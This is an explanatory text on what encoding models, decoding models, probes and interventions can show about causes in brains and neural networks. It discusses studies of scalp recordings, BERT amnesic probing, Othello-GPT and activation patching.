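Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions follow from encoding models, decoding models and the two together. Their rules apply to individual units, such as voxels, neurons or electrical rhythms recorded at the scalp. A unit is relevant in an encoding model if its activity depends on the stimulus or response. It is relevant in a decoding model if adding it to all the other recorded units improves the decoder's prediction.

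| Relevant in encoding model | Relevant in decoding model | When the researcher controls the stimulus | When the researcher records a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | The stimulus affects the unit | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | The stimulus does not affect the unit | The unit does not cause the response |
| Not tested | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Not tested | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
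| Yes | Yes | The stimulus affects the unit | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | The stimulus affects the unit only indirectly | The unit is not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps to interpret other units | Not a cause, but helps to interpret other units |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor helpful | Neither a cause nor helpful |

Only an encoding model with a controlled stimulus gives a clear answer on its own, whether or not the unit is relevant. If a stimulus and a unit's activity vary together, the stimulus affects the activity, the activity affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. A researcher who chooses the stimuli at random rules out the last two possibilities, because nothing in the participant's brain can influence a random choice.

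Researchers can't assign responses at random. If they record activity before a person moves a hand, the movement can't have caused that activity, but a third process may have caused both. An encoding model therefore can't show that a unit contributes to the movement, although it can rule out units whose activity is unrelated to it.

Decoding models are inconclusive about whether a stimulus affects a particular unit, because a unit's relevance to the decoder depends on the other units. If a stimulus affects unit 1, and unit 1 affects unit 2, a decoder that has unit 1 gains nothing from unit 2, even though the stimulus affects both. The opposite error occurs in the earlier example of two units with the same noise, where the decoder needs a unit that doesn't respond to the stimulus. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a unit provides "brain state context", and they consider finding it a benefit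 of decoding, not a flaw.

Combining the models can therefore reveal more than either one alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 men who were told to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The encoding model identified rhythms that changed with the instruction. Comparing it with a decoding model suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms of 8 to 14 cycles per second over sensorimotor areas, visual areas or both. "Directly" here means only that the effect doesn't pass through another recorded unit. Rhythms in higher areas, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, seemed to change only because other cortical activity had changed.

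The rules assume that causal effects never cancel exactly. If a stimulus raised a unit's activity by one route and lowered it equally by another, the encoding model would wrongly classify the unit as unaffected. The rules also assume that researchers know which units are relevant, but in a real experiment a weak effect may not reach statistical significance. Even the clearest rule establishes only that the stimulus changes the activity, not that later processing uses the change.

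### What happens when a region is left out

Researchers often analyse only some regions, because they chose them in advance or couldn't record the others. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, calculated how this affects the weights in two imaginary brains. They assumed linear relations and unlimited data, so the errors don't come from a badly fitted model or too few measurements.

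In the first brain, a stimulus such as the brightness of an image affects four regions, V, D, C and T.

| Region | True effect of the stimulus | Encoding weight | Decoding weight, all regions | Decoding weight, V left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | – |
| D | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1/7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/7 |
| T | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/7 |

The encoding weights are all correct whether or not the researcher includes V, because the researcher fits each region separately. The full decoder uses only V, which might suggest that the stimulus doesn't affect the other regions. Without V, the decoder gives C a negative weight, although the stimulus increases activity in C.

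In the second brain, the researcher records how well a person performs a movement and wants to know which regions influence the performance.

| Region | True effect on performance | Encoding weight | Decoding weight, all regions | Decoding weight, M left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | −1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| C | −1 | −4/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| M | 1 | 4/5 | 1 | – |
| D | 0 | −12/5 | 0 | −2/5 |

None of the three analyses gives the right effects here. Region D has by far the largest encoding weight but no effect on performance, and the encoding weight for T has the wrong sign. The full decoder gives weight to M but not to T or C, which also influence performance. If the researcher leaves out M, C appears to improve performance, although its real effect is to reduce it. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup conclude that researchers who want to know how a brain produces behaviour need methods designed to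 find causes.

### Networks that encode properties they don't need

Researchers can train artificial networks on tasks for which they know a property is useless. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense can't help a network solve this version, because it never varies. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with varied tenses. They did the same for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

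They then froze the networks and trained probes on sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives the accuracy for one of the networks, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Property | Training data in which the property varied (%) | Training data in which it never varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
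| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Probes decoded the property almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped with the task. Much of the information came from the word features the networks started with, which another system had learned from a large amount of text. When the networks started with random word features instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63 per cent, but it was still almost the same for both versions of the training data.

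A network could need the words that indicate tense for reasons unrelated to tense. For example, it might have to distinguish "was" from "had" even if every sentence is in the past tense. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this difficulty with strings made of the letters a and b. The network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings, so it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect the c with accuracy considerably above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks may keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

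### Removing a feature from BERT

If a network uses a feature, removing the feature from its activity should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction that the probe used. For a probe with weights w, scaled to a length of 1, the new activity is

a′ = a − (a·w)w

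where a·w is the weighted sum that the probe computes. After this step the probe's score is the same for every word. But a new probe may find the property in another direction, so the researchers trained one and removed its direction too. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always choosing the most common label. The method is called *iterative nullspace projection*.

They applied it to BERT's final layer and passed the altered activity to the part of BERT that predicts words. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was normally right about 94 per cent of the time. Any damage to the activity might lower this figure, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

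| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed grammatical category | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad grammatical category | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
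| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified where phrases start and end far better than the baseline, but removing this information didn't harm word prediction. Removing the broad grammatical category lowered word prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4 or 5. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed word prediction. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property can be decodable without mattering to word prediction.

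The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the type of word. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing the broad category lowered accuracy from 78 to 4 per cent for conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with words that carry more meaning, for example predicting "rotate" instead of "and", as one would expect if it no longer had the category it needed.

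Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. When the word was hidden, removing the broad category had its largest effects around the third layer and at the twelfth, although probes could decode the category accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a feature is easiest to decode may therefore not be the one where it matters most.

### When removal damages other features

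Iterative nullspace projection often removes far more than the feature. Removing 738 directions from a layer of 768 units leaves very little of the original activity, which is why removing random directions was almost as harmful for grammatical relations.

The difference between weights and patterns explains part of the problem. In the earlier example, one unit's activity is s + n and the other's is n, where s is the feature. Suppose n is another feature that the network needs. The best probe uses the direction (1, −1). Removing it leaves both units with an activity of s/2 + n, from which a second probe can still partly read s. Removing the second probe's direction as well leaves no activity, so the network also loses n. The difference of means is (2, 0). Removing this direction instead leaves the units with activities of 0 and n, so it erases s in one step without affecting n.

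Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests on BERT with better methods. *Mean projection* removes one direction for each category, which is the difference between that category's average activity and the average for all the other categories. They compared mean projection with the original method, and compared each method with removing the same number of random directions.

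| Property | Original method (%) | Random directions, same number (%) | Mean projection (%) | Random directions, same number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed category | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad category | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

BERT predicted words with 94.1 per cent accuracy before anything was removed. With the original method, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of the three tests, so those two tests gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions. Removing that many random directions barely lowered accuracy, while removing the property lowered it by between 7 and 29 points. This is much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical information to predict words, though it also suggests that BERT relies on that information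 much less than the original experiment indicated.

The size of the effect is still uncertain because it depends on the removal method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried LEACE, which is designed to remove everything a linear classifier could use while changing the activity as little as possible. When they removed information about grammatical relations, word prediction was 86.8 per cent accurate after LEACE and 79.5 per cent after mean projection, although probes for the property did equally badly after both. A single removal experiment can therefore show that a property matters, but it is a poor measure of how much it matters.

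Even a precise method can't separate features that always occur together. If nouns are longer than other words, as in an earlier example, and BERT uses only length, removing category would remove length too. Word prediction would get worse, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that BERT uses category.

To check for this, Elazar and colleagues removed the property, gave the network the correct labels back, and retrained its final step. If this restores accuracy, the loss of the labels may explain the original drop. With the more precise methods, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored accuracy to about 97 per cent for all three properties. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because retraining can teach the final step to use labels it didn't use before.

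Finding no damage is also hard to interpret, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may recover the feature from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible and removed its broad category from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read the category almost as well as before.

### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

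Researchers can also change a feature's value, rather than remove the feature, and check whether the output changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

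The network, called Othello-GPT, had eight layers of 512 units. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of squares, such as "E3", with no description of the board or the rules. In new games, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because another version still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent when its training data left out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

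Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the seventh layer, but about 26 per cent of the time on the untrained network, so they probably weren't computing the board state themselves.

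To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe would report a different board. For example, they might turn one white disc black. The change was

a′ = a − α ∂L/∂a

where L is the probe's loss if the altered board is treated as the correct answer, and α sets the size of the step. This is how researchers usually train a probe, except that they adjust the activity and leave the probe's weights alone. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activity from earlier moves, which still reflects the original board.

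A different board allows different legal moves, so the researchers could check whether the network's predictions were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained on average about 2.7 errors when the researchers left the network's activity unchanged, and about 0.1 when they changed it. The method worked equally well for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the network wasn't just recalling what usually follows a familiar position.

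These results are strong evidence that the activity the probe reads affects the predictions. One disc can affect which moves are legal on several squares, so a change that merely disrupted the network would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves.

The linear probes had failed because the first researchers labelled the squares by colour, not because the network represented the board in a complicated format. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used the same network and found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The players alternate, so a disc that counts as "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. To find a disc's colour from this representation, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Adding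 the linear directions to the network's activity also changed the moves it predicted.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all the models learned the board layout and that their learned features were very similar. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on one network's design. But it is mainly evidence that the information is present, and the evidence that a network uses it still comes from the interventions.

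### When patching opens an unused pathway

An intervention can produce the expected behaviour and still mislead researchers about how the network normally works. *Activation patching* copies activity from a network's run on one input into its run on a second input. Researchers can also copy only the part of that activity that lies along one direction. If the network then gives the output expected for the first input, they often conclude that it stores the feature in that direction.

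Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) challenged this conclusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A simple network illustrates their argument. It receives a number x and has three units with activity (x, 0, x). Its output, twice the second unit plus the third, is always x. The first unit contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output, but its activity is always 0, so the network relies only on the third.

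The direction (1, 1, 0) gives equal weight to the first two units, and a probe can read x from it perfectly. Suppose the current input is 1, which produces activity of (1, 0, 1), and the researcher copies the value along this direction from a run with an input of 3. The activity becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network would produce the same output for an input of 3, but the third unit hasn't changed. The patch used information in the first unit to activate the second, which plays no part in normal processing.

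Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in GPT-2 Small, for instance in a task where the model had to name the correct one of two people mentioned in a sentence. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also rule out explanations most researchers would consider correct. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

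The reply is a good reason not to dismiss patching in general, but the three-unit example still shows that changing the output isn't enough. One check is whether the altered activity resembles anything the network produces without patching. In the example, the second unit is 0 for every input but becomes 1 after the patch. Another check is to patch the units separately. Patching either of the first two alone has no effect, whereas patching the third alone changes the output to 3.

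Researchers also cannot use how well a direction decodes a feature to infer how strongly it affects behaviour. In the 2025 AxBench comparison described earlier, directions that were about equally good at detecting concepts differed in how well they steered the output.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property. That part's activity must carry information about the property, and the rest of the network must use that information for its task. The activity must also be able to misrepresent the property, meaning that if it indicates the wrong value, the network should behave as if that value were correct.

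The last criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, separates representation from correlation. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine doesn't misrepresent anything. A map that shows a bridge in the wrong place does, because people use the map to find their way and will go to the wrong place. To test a network for misrepresentation, researchers can change its activity so that a probe decodes the wrong value, then check whether the output fits that value.

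Othello-GPT meets the first criterion well, because probes with a hidden layer could read the board accurately. The interventions provide evidence for the other two. Li and colleagues edited the network's activity to change a disc's colour but left the list of moves in the input unchanged, so the activity no longer matched the actual game. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

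The evidence for use is a little weaker than the evidence for misrepresentation, because an artificial change might have activated a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The network's natural mistakes would provide a further test. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games gave an illegal move the highest probability about 5 per cent of the time. If the probes decoded an incorrect board in those positions, and the move would have been legal on that board, the network would be misrepresenting the game without any intervention.

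Phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer meet only the first of Harding's criteria. Probes can read them, so the layer carries information about them. But removing that information didn't make word prediction worse, so there is no evidence that the layer represents phrase boundaries in order to predict words. BERT may still use them in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues found that when the word to be predicted was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers made BERT's predictions less accurate.
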